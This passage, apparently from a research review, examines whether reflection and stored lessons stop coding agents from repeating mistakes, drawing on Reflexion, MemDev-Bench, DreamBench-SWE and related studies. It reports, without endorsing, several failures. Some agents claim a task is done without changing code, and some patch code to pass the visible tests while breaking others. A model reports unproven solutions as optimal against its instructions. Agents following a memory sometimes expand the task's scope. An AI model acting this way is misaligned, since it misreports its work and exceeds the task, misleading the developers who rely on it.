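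When results should apply to new tasks, adding tasks usually improves the estimate more than adding runs per task. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Zhou and colleagues suggest running each task two or three times in a pilot to estimate the ICC, then using the rest of the budget for new tasks.

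Small effects take many runs to detect, even on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs. At typical variability, detecting a 2-point improvement would take nine full runs, or 4,500 attempts, per agent.

### Task order and leaked answers

What an agent learns or writes down in an early session can affect every later one, helping if it is the correct build step and hurting if it is a false explanation. Results from one sequence therefore depend partly on the order of its problems. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the problems within each stage of a task and average over five sequences. All sessions in a sequence share one memory store, so 40 sessions in one sequence are closer to one independent test of the memory system than to 40.

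Tasks from a real repository can't be shuffled so freely, because a later task may contain the answer to an earlier one. MemDev-Bench keeps them in order and uses only changes that developers had merged or closed before work on the test task began. Reviewers also removed any of these changes that gave the solution away. The benchmark freezes the memory store before the test, so the agent can't carry what it learns from one test run into the next.

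The web is a much larger source of leaked answers, because SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories and their fixes are still online. With unrestricted web access, MemDev-Bench's agent solved 93.3% of 344 tasks without any memory, often by finding the published fix. When MemDev-Bench blocked those routes, the agent solved 73.2%. A memory system therefore has 26.8% of tasks to improve on when the routes are blocked, but only 6.7% when web access is open.

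To close the leak, the researchers switched off web search and stopped the agent from reading the fix in the repository's version history, downloading a newer release of the project or finding an installed copy elsewhere on the machine. They still let the agent install other packages, since many tasks need them.

A team replaying its own sessions has the same problem. If it waits until December to replay Tuesday's session, the repository's history may contain the changed test command and AGENTS.md may contain the lesson, in which case even a plain retry would test the remedy.

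### Hidden regressions

A remedy can prevent the mistake and still leave the code worse. The tests written for a bug check only that bug, so Ye and colleagues also ran each project's full test suite on the retries that had passed. They compared the results with two runs of the correct fix and ignored any test that failed in either, since it might be unreliable. Of the passing plain retries, 3 of 54 broke something else, compared with 11 of 71 passing retries given the transcript.

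The recurrence rate can also be low because the agent gave up before it reached the decision. Recording both whether it finished the task and whether it repeated the mistake reveals when this happens.

Other regressions appear in tasks the agent could already do. MemDev-Bench measures them by pairing every no-memory run with every memory run on the same task. "Rescue" is the share of pairs where only the memory run succeeds, and "harm" is the share where only the no-memory run does. Rescue minus harm equals the change in the success rate.

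Even if memory has no effect, rescue and harm will both average 25% on a task the agent solves half the time, so neither number should be compared with zero. The difference between them shows the net effect, but not how many individual failures memory caused. To count those, MemDev-Bench examined the failed runs and attributed a failure to memory only if memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision.

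### A protocol for a team's own logs

A team with saved trajectories can measure its own recurrence rate first and test a remedy afterwards.

1. Choose a cut-off date and collect the corrected mistakes from before it by a fixed rule, such as every correction in one month. Picking only the most frequent mistakes would include some that were frequent by chance, and those would become rarer without a remedy. Write a definition of each mistake.

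2. Calculate the current recurrence rate from the sessions after the cut-off. Note whether a lesson was already available at each opportunity, although the rate doesn't show what any lesson contributed.

3. Rebuild the starting point of as many opportunities as possible. Restore the code, dependencies, context files and memory store as they were, then remove the lesson under test. Hide later commits and block web pages that contain the answer. Record how many opportunities couldn't be rebuilt, because they may differ from the rest.

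4. Run two or three plain retries of each opportunity as a pilot. If the agent almost never repeats a mistake, a lesson about it has little to improve. The pilot also provides the ICC needed to choose a sample size.

5. Decide on the main comparison, the number of runs and the stopping point before starting the test. In Ye and colleagues' study, the estimated benefit of the transcript was 18.6 points after the first 46 tasks and 9.4 after all 75.

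6. Run the arms close together in time and in random order, with the same model version, settings and limits. Include new plain retries, because reusing the pilot would bring back the selection problem if its results influenced which mistakes stayed in the test. Add some unrelated tasks to look for harm.

7. Have someone who doesn't know the arm decide whether each run repeats the mistake. Run the full test suite, and record the cost and whether the agent finished.

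8. Calculate the difference between arms at each opportunity, then average. For the interval, resample whole mistakes with all their opportunities. Publish the counts as well as the percentages.

A test with 40 mistakes, three opportunities to repeat each one, and two arms takes 240 runs. It provides 120 pairs, roughly enough to detect a drop in the recurrence rate from 50% to 37% if the pairs are independent. If the lesson's effect varies a lot between mistakes, the team will need to test more mistakes.

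Teams that can't rebuild old sessions can have the harness load the lesson in a random half of new sessions and withhold it from the rest. This tests the lesson on real work, but each opportunity is observed with or without the lesson, but not both, so detecting the same drop would take about 210 opportunities per arm. Developers also have to put up with some preventable mistakes, so the method is unsuitable for mistakes as serious as deleting user data.

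## Reflection after a failed attempt

The simplest remedy, which researchers call reflection, is to have the agent write down what went wrong and then try the same task again. The harness puts this note straight into the next prompt, so the lesson can't get lost between sessions. In recent experiments, however, reflection often does little better than a plain retry unless the feedback identifies what was wrong.

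### The Reflexion loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave the idea its best-known form:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict, then writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts the task again with the lesson in the agent's context.

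The loop stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. If $x$ is the task and $M_t$ the stored lessons at try $t$, then

$$\tau_t = \text{Act}(x, M_t), \qquad e_t = \text{Evaluate}(\tau_t), \qquad \ell_t = \text{Reflect}(\tau_t, e_t, M_t)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory, $e_t$ the verdict and $\ell_t$ the new lesson. $M_{t+1}$ is $M_t$ with $\ell_t$ added, cut to the latest one to three lessons to save space. The weights never change.

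In one run, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a simulated household. It picked up the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In the lesson it wrote after failing, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next try, it went to desk 1 first and finished the task.

That run comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, and its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without lessons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 scored 91% and GPT-4 alone scored 80%. However, Reflexion could write and test several programs per problem, while GPT-4 alone wrote one.

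A smaller experiment tested parts of the loop separately on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with the full loop, in which it also wrote its own tests. With tests but no written lessons it still solved 60%, so adding lessons to the tests solved four more problems. With lessons but no tests it solved only 52%, because it had no way to check whether a program was already correct and made harmful edits.

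Reflection also depended on good tests. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Reflexion scored 77%, below GPT-4's 80%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the lower score to the tests the agent wrote. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

### Knowing when an answer is wrong

In some early studies, the evaluator had the answer key. Reflexion's question-answering agent, for example, learned after each try whether its answer matched the correct one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without the key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when it revised only the answers that the key marked wrong. When it had to review every answer without the key, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round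 and 89.0% after two.

An answer key can make reflection look useful even if the model learns nothing from reflecting. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when it reflected with access to the key. But it would have reached about 88% by guessing among the remaining options, at most twice, whenever it was wrong. When it reflected without the key, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

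Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning. A newer paper, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this. They planted errors partway through models' reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models corrected them within the same answer. But correcting a planted error is easier in one respect than reviewing a finished answer, because there is always something to fix.

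Coding agents often have outside feedback because they can run tests. An agent that reviews code without a failing test is closer to GPT-4 checking its answers without an answer key, and it may break working code.

### The price of a repair

Reflection uses computation that could go to fresh attempts instead. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches when both generated the same total number of programs. On a set of programming puzzles, GPT-4 did slightly better when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 fresh ones (1.05 times the success rate). When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, it did slightly worse than with 22 fresh ones (0.97 times).

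The weak point was GPT-4's explanation of the failure. Olausson and colleagues had experienced programmers and GPT-4 each explain 40 failing programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs based on the explanations. Its repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% with its own. They judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. The programmers also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

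Later models make better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found that repair matched or beat five fresh programs for three of four models on HumanEval. Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% with repair and 90.9% with fresh programs, although the fresh programs used twice as many tokens. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did better with fresh programs. The repairs and the fresh programs used different temperatures, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

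The repair rate also depended on the type of error. Models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the error message includes the undefined name, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns a wrong answer.

Showing a very small model its failed program can be worse than showing it nothing. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters up to eight retries per problem. It solved 74.9% of problems with plain retries, in which it didn't see its failed program, and 68.8% when it did see it, whether or not it also received the test output or an instruction to diagnose the failure first. Across three model sizes, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program when the model saw it, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the near-copies by roughly a third. A model with 7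 billion parameters did about as well with diagnosis as with plain retries, but diagnosis used 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Retrying 181 failed repairs

These experiments used short, self-contained programs. The study of 75 real Python bugs by Ye and colleagues tests reflection in whole repositories, where an agent has to find the right code before changing it. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini and had at most eight responses per attempt to read files, edit them and run tests. Each of its 181 failures then received one retry in each of five conditions:

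- a plain retry
- a shortened transcript of the failed attempt
- a lesson the model wrote from that transcript, listing suspected files and functions, the root cause, what failed and what to do next
- an automatic digest of the failing tests, error lines and edited files
- the lesson and the digest together

The first two results columns below use only the tests for the bug. The last two come from the full-suite check described earlier, and the final column doesn't count a retry as a success if it failed another test.

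| Retry | Fixed the bug | Gain over plain retry, points (95% interval) | Failed another test | Gain after full-suite check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.8% | – | 3 of 54 | – |
| Transcript | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) | 11 of 71 | +5.0 |
| Lesson | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) | 3 of 67 | +7.2 |
| Digest | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) | 9 of 64 | +2.2 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) | 16 of 72 | +2.8 |

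None of the gains is statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. The data are consistent with either a useful improvement or no improvement.

Writing a lesson had no visible advantage over passing on the transcript. Retries with a lesson fixed 1.7 points fewer failures than retries with the transcript, with an interval of −8.7 to +4.9 for the difference. The lesson also cost more, adding about 0.9 cents to a 2.1-cent retry, compared with 0.4 cents for the transcript.

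The full-suite check changes the ranking. The lesson keeps its whole gain, while the transcript and both digest conditions lose about half or more of theirs. This may be because an agent that sees exactly how its last patch failed writes the next one to pass those tests. However, Ye and colleagues added the check after seeing the main results, and some of the broken tests only concerned formatting or timing. Without those tests, the gains range from 3.9 to 6.7 points, and the lesson is barely ahead of the transcript.

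Retry outcomes clustered by failure. No retry succeeded for 63 of the 181 failures, and all five succeeded for 17. If every retry had had the same 36% chance of success, about 19 failures would have had no successful retry and only one would have had five.

### Fewer retries without an edit

Memory mainly affected whether the agent edited anything. About 31% of plain retries ended without a change to any source file, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript and 18% with the lesson. The agent declared the task done without changing the code in 22 plain retries, but in only four retries with the transcript.

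Among retries that edited a file changed by the correct fix, success rates were similar, at 44% for plain retries, 46% with the transcript and 47% with the lesson. Lessons named such a file in 93% of cases, but this was rarely new information when the first attempt had edited something, because 95% of those attempts had already edited such a file.

The study is a weak test of whether lessons prevent repeated mistakes. In 81 of the 181 original failures, the agent hadn't edited any source file, so there was no wrong code for a lesson to correct. A memory that gets the agent to attempt a fix can raise the success rate without preventing any known mistake.

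The larger GPT-5.4 failed 85 of its 450 first attempts at the same bugs, and a plain retry fixed 43.5% of those failures. Retrying with the transcript raised that rate by 10.6 points and retrying with the lesson raised it by 7.1, but both intervals again include zero. The difference between the lesson and the transcript was −3.5 points (−14.1 to +8.2).

Ye and colleagues retried both models' failures again to isolate the effect of a failure notice. One condition included only the notice. An infrastructure error cut the smaller model's run short at 156 failures.

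| Model | Plain retry | Notice only | Transcript | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 156 failures | 28% | 31% | 43% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, 85 failures | 48% | 41% | 58% | 47% |

The notice alone made no significant difference for either model. The transcript beat the notice by 12.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini, which was the only significant result among the twelve planned comparisons in this test. The lesson wasn't clearly better than the notice for either model. So the details of the failed attempt probably help, but there is less evidence that a model's summary of them helps.

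The setup may have affected these results. Many attempts ended because the agent used up its eight responses, and a plain retry might stop early less often with a higher limit. The same model wrote the lessons at a low reasoning setting, so a stronger model might write better ones.

### Feedback that names the defect

Reflection did much better when the problem had already been diagnosed. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), twelve GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote solvers for 81 optimisation problems, using a prescribed algorithm. A judge model read each solver's code and explained any violation of the instructions. With reflection, 66% of retries succeeded, compared with 39% of fresh attempts.

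The most common violation was reporting a solution as optimal without proving it, which the instructions already prohibited. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 92 of the 96 cases. Across all models and violations, the judge rejected 64 fresh retries but only 5 retries with reflection. After the judge had explained a violation, the next attempt with reflection met every requirement in 41 of 44 cases. This is good evidence that a specific correction can stop an agent from repeating a mistake within a task.

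Reflection helped far less when a solver's answer failed only because it wasn't good enough, and the feedback was only that it had to improve. The fresh attempts received neither the judge's explanation nor the earlier code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the written reflection from that of the explanation it was based on. Fresh attempts also caught up in most cases when models had ten attempts, with nine of the twelve models solving every problem without reflection and ten with it.

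Models may also need training to use such feedback. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a second attempt at the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model recovered from 11.6% of failures when it saw its failed patch and the test output, but from 13.7% when it started afresh. After training on recovery from such failures, it recovered from 19.0% with the feedback and 17.0% without it. When the trained agent saw only the failed patch, it recovered from 15.7%, fewer than with no feedback at all. The test output came from the benchmark's own scoring tests, which an agent wouldn't have when working on a new issue.

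### Lessons about the wrong task

An agent that has to guess why it failed can write a false lesson and then follow it. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) calls this memory confabulation. The paper examines published logs from Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5-turbo on ALFWorld, where a useless action produces only the message "Nothing happens".

The agent wrote at least one lesson in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of those, at least half of the lessons after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, which is how Dixit and colleagues define a stalled memory. None of the 121 lessons from the stalled tasks mentioned the correct object. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its lessons were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct task description appeared at the start of every attempt.

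To fix this, they wrote a program that picks out actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating. The model then had to explain these failures instead of diagnosing the whole attempt itself. The share of lessons that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156). The new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact object names, so the extracted failures may account for only part of the increase.

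Yet the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when it had no memory. GPT-4o-mini named the correct object in every lesson and also solved only two. Most of these tasks were probably too hard for the models whatever the lessons contained. False lessons may have caused the failures in the two tasks that the agent solved without memory. It solved each of those in a single trial, compared with seven and eight trials in the original logs, but each task was rerun only once.

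The same pattern can occur in coding tasks. On a HumanEval problem about finding where a polynomial equals zero, the agent wrote in nine lessons that its function didn't update the bounds of its search, but it never worked out which input made the function loop forever. When the researchers supplied the failing test and error type on four stalled problems, the agent solved two, the same number as without that information, but not the same two.

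Agents seem to invent evidence less often when they have detailed test output. Only 7 of the 181 lessons in the Python bug study mentioned a test or exception that wasn't in the record. That check can't detect a wrong diagnosis based on real errors, such as blaming the imports when the package hasn't been built.

A wrong lesson can misdirect every remaining attempt, so hiding the lessons some of the time may help. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reran Reflexion on ALFWorld with GPT-4o-mini and six attempts per task. The agent solved 74.6% of tasks without lessons, 76.1% when it always saw them and 81.3% when the harness hid them at random a quarter of the time. After five attempts on HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, it reached 50% without lessons and 49% with them. In the original Reflexion experiments, retries without lessons solved none of the failed questions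 on this benchmark.

### From a retry to a later session

Within a task, reflection is most useful when the failed attempt revealed a fact that the next attempt needs, such as where a lamp is or which rule the program broke. It can also keep an agent from stopping too early. It helps much less if the agent can't find the cause of the failure or can't fix it.

Improvement on a retry doesn't show that the mistake will recur less often in later sessions, because a retry guarantees that the agent receives the lesson, which a later session does not. With the made-up values used earlier for the chain from writing a lesson to applying it, the same lesson would reduce recurrence by 19 points on a retry and 13 points in later sessions.

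A lesson can also help on a retry by recording details that won't matter again, such as which desk the lamp is on. Bai and colleagues tested Reflexion with three models on two benchmarks. On WebShop, where every attempt repeats the same shopping request, Reflexion changed the share of solved tasks by −4 to +16 points compared with plain retry. On MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks where each attempt uses a new version of the task, the change was −1.3 to +3.4 points. Plain retry already solved over 80% of the MiniWoB tasks, which left less room for improvement, so the new versions may not be the main reason for the smaller gains.

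Finally, success on a retry doesn't show whether the agent avoided its earlier mistake. In the running example, suppose the agent fails on Monday, writes a lesson about the unbuilt package and completes the form on its second attempt. The retry counts as a success whether the agent ran the build first or rewrote the imports again, saw the tests fail and only then ran the build.

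## What stored lessons do for later tasks

A stored lesson can help in a later session only if the harness finds it among many others, and the new task may have little in common with the old one. Controlled tests of memory systems give very different results. On ordinary GitHub issues, memory raised the success rate by one or two percentage points overall. On tasks built around facts that an agent couldn't guess, it raised the rate from 12% to about 50%. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the agent could have found the information it needed without memory.

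### From a finished run to a later prompt

A lesson memory works in five steps. After a run finishes, an evaluator judges whether it succeeded, and a model reads the trajectory and writes a lesson. The harness stores the lesson under an index. When a later task begins, the harness retrieves the lessons that seem relevant and inserts them into the agent's context.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Exp*, built a detailed version for fixing GitHub issues:

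1. **Judge.** The system compares each past patch with the known correct fix and labels the run a success or a failure. Failures also get a cause, such as looking in the wrong part of the code.
2. **Extract.** A model writes down how the run understood the problem and which general strategies apply to the change. One stored strategy is to add a warning before removing an old feature.
3. **Index.** The model gives the issue a general type, such as "VariableReferenceError", and describes when such errors arise. The system converts both into embeddings.
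4. **Retrieve.** A search returns the entries most similar to the new issue, and a second model picks the few it considers helpful.
5. **Insert.** Another model rewrites each old experience to fit the new issue and suggests where in the code to start.

One of their examples is a bug in Django, a Python web framework, that made every checkbox in a group appear ticked. One component was changing a dictionary it shared with the others. Without stored experience, the agent copied the dictionary only where the symptom appeared. With a lesson about how methods handle their parameters, it fixed the component that was changing the dictionary.

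SWE-Exp's lessons drew on the correct fix. The success labels come from that fix, and one published lesson includes the phrase "The golden patch reveals", which refers to it. A working agent that fails usually has no correct fix to learn from unless a developer has since written one, so it would have to rely on tests or its own judgement, and both can be wrong.

SWE-Exp solved 73.0% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 4 Sonnet, more than earlier systems built on other frameworks. Besides using stored experience, it searches through many possible sequences of edits and splits the work between two agents, so the 73.0% doesn't show how much the experience contributed.

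### What to keep from a run

Memory designs differ in how much of a run they keep. ExpeL, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), compares failed and successful attempts at training tasks and has a model write general rules from them. On later tasks, the agent receives these rules along with a few successful runs from similar tasks. ReasoningBank, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), stores short reasoning strategies from both successes and failures. A model judges whether each run succeeded, so the system doesn't need an answer key.

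General rules apply widely but leave more for the agent to work out. In the running example, the rule "check that dependencies are built before changing code" would have pointed the agent to the dependencies on Tuesday, but the agent would still have had to find out which package was missing and how to build it.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store memories for parts of a task instead of whole tasks. In the DreamBench-SWE paper, Singh cites an average gain of 4.7 percentage points for this design on SWE-bench Verified across four models. Smaller units could help because unrelated tasks often share a step. Monday's form field and Tuesday's feature, for example, both require running the tests. On Tuesday, the agent could therefore retrieve a memory about running tests even if a search based on the developer's request found nothing.

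At the other extreme, a system can keep the raw trajectories. No model decides what mattered, so there is no risk of one writing a wrong lesson or dropping a necessary detail. But the later agent has to read far more text, much of it irrelevant.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization*, choose which memories to keep by testing them. They generate several candidate memories from a trajectory and run the agent with each one. A candidate passes only if, compared with a run without memory, at least one of ten measures improves and none gets worse. The measures cover success, finding the right files and functions, and the number of steps. They then train a model to write memories like those that passed. This raised success rates by up to 5.25 points.

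The filter may not select memories that prevent mistakes in later work, because in the published procedure the agent tests each memory on the task it came from. A memory that records the solution to that task will do well even if it's useless for anything else. A memory with no effect can also pass if the second run happens to go better. Guo and colleagues did separately test memories that accumulate over a series of tasks, and report improvements there too.

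### Rescue and harm on GitHub issues

MemDev-Bench tests memory systems on later tasks from the same repository. Its creators, Chen and colleagues (a different team from SWE-Exp's), used Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent worked through earlier tasks in date order while a memory system built its store, then tried each test task three times with the store frozen.

The researchers tested five memory systems: A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem. They used the 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, plus 50 that it usually solved. Each system built its store from three kinds of history:

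- Relevant history contained only related tasks, between 3 and 10 for each test task.
- Noisy history added unrelated tasks, for a total of 7 to 21.
- Repository history combined the related tasks with the most recent other work in the repository, for a total of 13 to 35.

The table gives averages over the five systems. As before, rescue is the share of run pairs in which only the run with memory succeeds, and harm is the share in which only the run without memory succeeds.

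| Tasks | Measure | Relevant | Noisy | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | Solved (35.3% without memory) | 39.9% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| | Rescue | 11.7% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| | Harm | 7.1% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Usually solved | Solved (94.0% without memory) | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| | Rescue | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| | Harm | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Among the tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved some with stored lessons that it had failed without them, but it also failed some that it had solved without them. These new failures cancelled 60% to 70% of the new successes, leaving a net gain of 3.5 to 4.7 points. Some of the changes in both directions were due to chance.

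Without memory, the agent usually solved 211 of the 344 tasks in this part of the benchmark. If the 50 sampled tasks are typical of those 211, memory would raise the overall success rate by about 2.3 percentage points with relevant history, 1.0 with noisy history and 1.4 with repository history. A team that tested memory only on tasks its agent had failed would expect a much larger benefit than it would get in everyday use.

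Results also depended on the memory system. With repository history, Claude-Mem solved 42.6% of the tasks that usually failed and had a harm rate of 4.8%. MemOS solved 35.3%, the same as with no memory, because its rescue and harm rates were both 9.9%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to increase harm without hiding the useful memories. The claim that useful memories stay accessible is well supported, because rescue on the usually failed tasks barely changed. The evidence for increased harm is weaker. Average harm on those tasks rose from 7.1% to 8.0% when the researchers added unrelated tasks, but the 95% intervals for individual systems are mostly four to six points wide. Average harm was 7.0% with repository history, which also includes unrelated work.

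### Better edits in the same files

To find out how memory helped, the researchers looked at the 68 tasks that the agent had failed in all three runs without memory. Even in those runs, it had found 74.2% of the files that the correct fix changes. Only 2 of 18 combinations of system and history found a larger share, counting a version that received raw trajectories as one of the systems.

Memory more often improved the edits themselves. Without memory, the agent found 18.4% of the locations edited in the correct fix, and memory raised this by up to 4.1 percentage points. The share of the bug's tests that passed rose from 18.1% to between 23% and 29%.

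These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose tasks that the baseline runs had all failed. This selection also affects the figure for files, but that figure hardly improved with memory. So it seems the agent mostly knew which files to change and had more trouble working out what to change in them.

### Following a memory that doesn't fit

The researchers then examined failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh runs without memory. In 115 of these failures, a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. That is about 3.4% of the 3,420 runs (76 tasks, each run three times for every combination of five systems and three histories).

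The main problem was that agents treated a memory as the solution without checking whether it applied. The failures fell into four overlapping groups, and the build lesson from the running example could lead to any of them:

- **Compatibility mismatch.** The memory assumes something that is no longer true. The agent rebuilds the shared package on Thursday, when the real problem is that the package has a new name.
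- **Misapplied transfer.** The agent applies the old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, for example by building the shared package when a different one is missing.
- **Scope expansion.** The agent does more than the task needs. It might rewrite the whole build system so that no package can ever be missing.
- **Failure to revise.** The agent continues despite evidence against the memory. It might run the build again and again although each build succeeds and the error remains.

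Misapplied transfer was the most common failure, and it often happened after the agent had found the right files. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when the store contained only related tasks, so better filtering by topic won't remove them. A lesson needs to include the conditions under which it applies. For example, "if the compiled files are missing, build the shared package" is more useful than "build the shared package when imports fail" because the agent can check for the files before building.

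### Whole trajectories save steps

Chen and colleagues also gave the agent the complete trajectories of its earlier tasks, without selecting or summarising them. The agent solved about as many of the tasks it usually failed as it did with the memory systems. But across all 183 test tasks, it took 34% fewer steps than without memory, and 29% to 35% fewer than with the five memory systems.

About half of the saving came between the first and last edit. The agent also searched for and read fewer files. The researchers suggest that summaries leave out the order in which the earlier agent inspected code, tried changes and ran tests, and that this information saves work. That may be right, but the agent with full trajectories also didn't have to search for the relevant memory, so the comparison can't show whether the memory systems lost the information when they summarised it or failed to retrieve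 it.

On the usually failed tasks, the agent processed between 16 and 33 million input tokens per task when it read full trajectories, depending on the history, compared with about 6 million with the memory systems. Irrelevant history also seemed to do more harm than relevant history. On the usually solved tasks, harm rose from 0.7% with relevant history to 4.2% with noisy history.

### Plain context against memory systems

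Continual Learning Bench provides another comparison between keeping everything and keeping selected notes. Asawa and colleagues tested agents on sequences of related problems in six areas, including software, databases, sales forecasting and poker. They report the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement over a stateless run that the agent achieved. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

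| What carries over between problems | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0: the ten most relevant extracted memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Codex: one conversation, compacted as it grows | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE: a playbook updated after each problem | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad: notes that the model keeps updating | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

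Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It far outperformed the playbook and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the best overall result, 25.4%, and Claude Code with the same model reached 23.9%. As noted earlier, the published margins of error are too narrow, so small differences between systems mean little.

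Plain context can only outperform summaries while it fits in the model's context window. These sequences have 12 to 120 problems, but a busy repository can easily produce more text than any model can read at once. The results are a reason to avoid summarising too early, but they don't show how to handle a year of sessions.

The software task gave the least encouraging result for coding agents. It consists of 19 real bugs, nine from one Python library followed by ten from another. An agent that solves a bug in $s$ steps out of a maximum of 40 receives the reward

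$$r = 1 - \frac{s-1}{40}$$

and an unsolved bug scores 0. Memory can therefore raise the score by saving steps, even if the agent would have solved the bug anyway. Yet the best system scored about the same with and without its earlier experience.

This seems to conflict with the 34% saving in MemDev-Bench. The two experiments used different models, and MemDev-Bench used earlier tasks chosen because they were related to each test task. Lessons from one bug may help less with another if the two only come from the same library and year.

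### Facts that no agent could guess

In DreamBench-SWE, memory made a much larger difference. Singh built 60 traps, each a sequence of three sessions in a small repository. The first two sessions introduce a piece of information. The third requires a change that passes hidden tests only if the agent handles that information correctly.

In a typical trap, a reviewer says that all future exports from a module must use a private marker. The marker is a randomly generated string, so the agent can't know it from training or work it out from the code. Other traps include a design that has since changed, feedback that applies to only one module, and a false explanation for an unreliable test.

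Singh ran each trap three times per memory system, for 180 runs each, using Codex with GPT-5.5. The agent could edit code but had no way to run the Python tests. In a follow-up experiment with a plan fixed in advance, it passed 21 runs without memory. The three memory systems were all significantly better:

- Verbatim memory, which stores the exact text of each event, passed 82.
- A hybrid of verbatim records and model-written lessons passed 83.
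- Mem0, set to store the original text without extracting facts, passed 97.

The hybrid passed only one more run than verbatim memory, but used 174 million tokens compared with 2.2 million. Mem0's lead over the other two is not reliable either, because it disappears under some reasonable analyses of the data.

In Singh's earlier main experiment, several kinds of memory were useless. Retrieving raw trajectories, pieces of trajectories, session summaries, subtask records or a task list led to between 19 and 21 passes, the same as no memory. Written reflections reached 67, verbatim memory 89 and the hybrid 95. (Singh's subtask memory was a simple stand-in for the design by Shen and colleagues, so its score says little about theirs.)

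Every system had the same small limit on how much text it could insert. An entire trajectory wouldn't have fit, and the exact marker may have been in the part left out. This could explain why raw trajectories did so badly here and so well in MemDev-Bench, where the agent received them in full.

The Mem0 configuration that passed 97 runs in the follow-up had passed only 20 in the main experiment. A fault in the earlier setup may explain the difference, since the follow-up required systems to pass technical checks first. In an even earlier experiment, a small technical detail caused a failure. Mem0 found the right memory but had replaced an ordinary hyphen in the marker with a non-breaking one, which looks almost identical, and the hidden test rejected the result.

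### When an empty memory is better

The traps test several different skills. In the main experiment, both of these systems did best on exact recall:

| What the trap requires | Verbatim memory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Recall an exact string or rule | 48/54 | 46/54 |
| Find the relevant fact among similar ones | 15/18 | 12/18 |
| Use the new fact instead of an outdated one | 13/21 | 8/21 |
| Carry a changed rule over to a new place | 0/3 | 0/3 |
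| Combine information from several events | 6/21 | 7/21 |
| Apply feedback only where it belongs | 4/18 | 3/18 |
| Decide between conflicting sources | 3/15 | 3/15 |
| Follow the project's procedure for a change | 0/12 | 7/12 |
| Ignore a lesson that later proved false | 0/12 | 8/12 |
| Recognise that no memory is relevant | 0/6 | 1/6 |

Without memory, the agent passed all 18 runs in the last two rows because it had no false or irrelevant memories to follow. Those runs account for most of its 21 passes.

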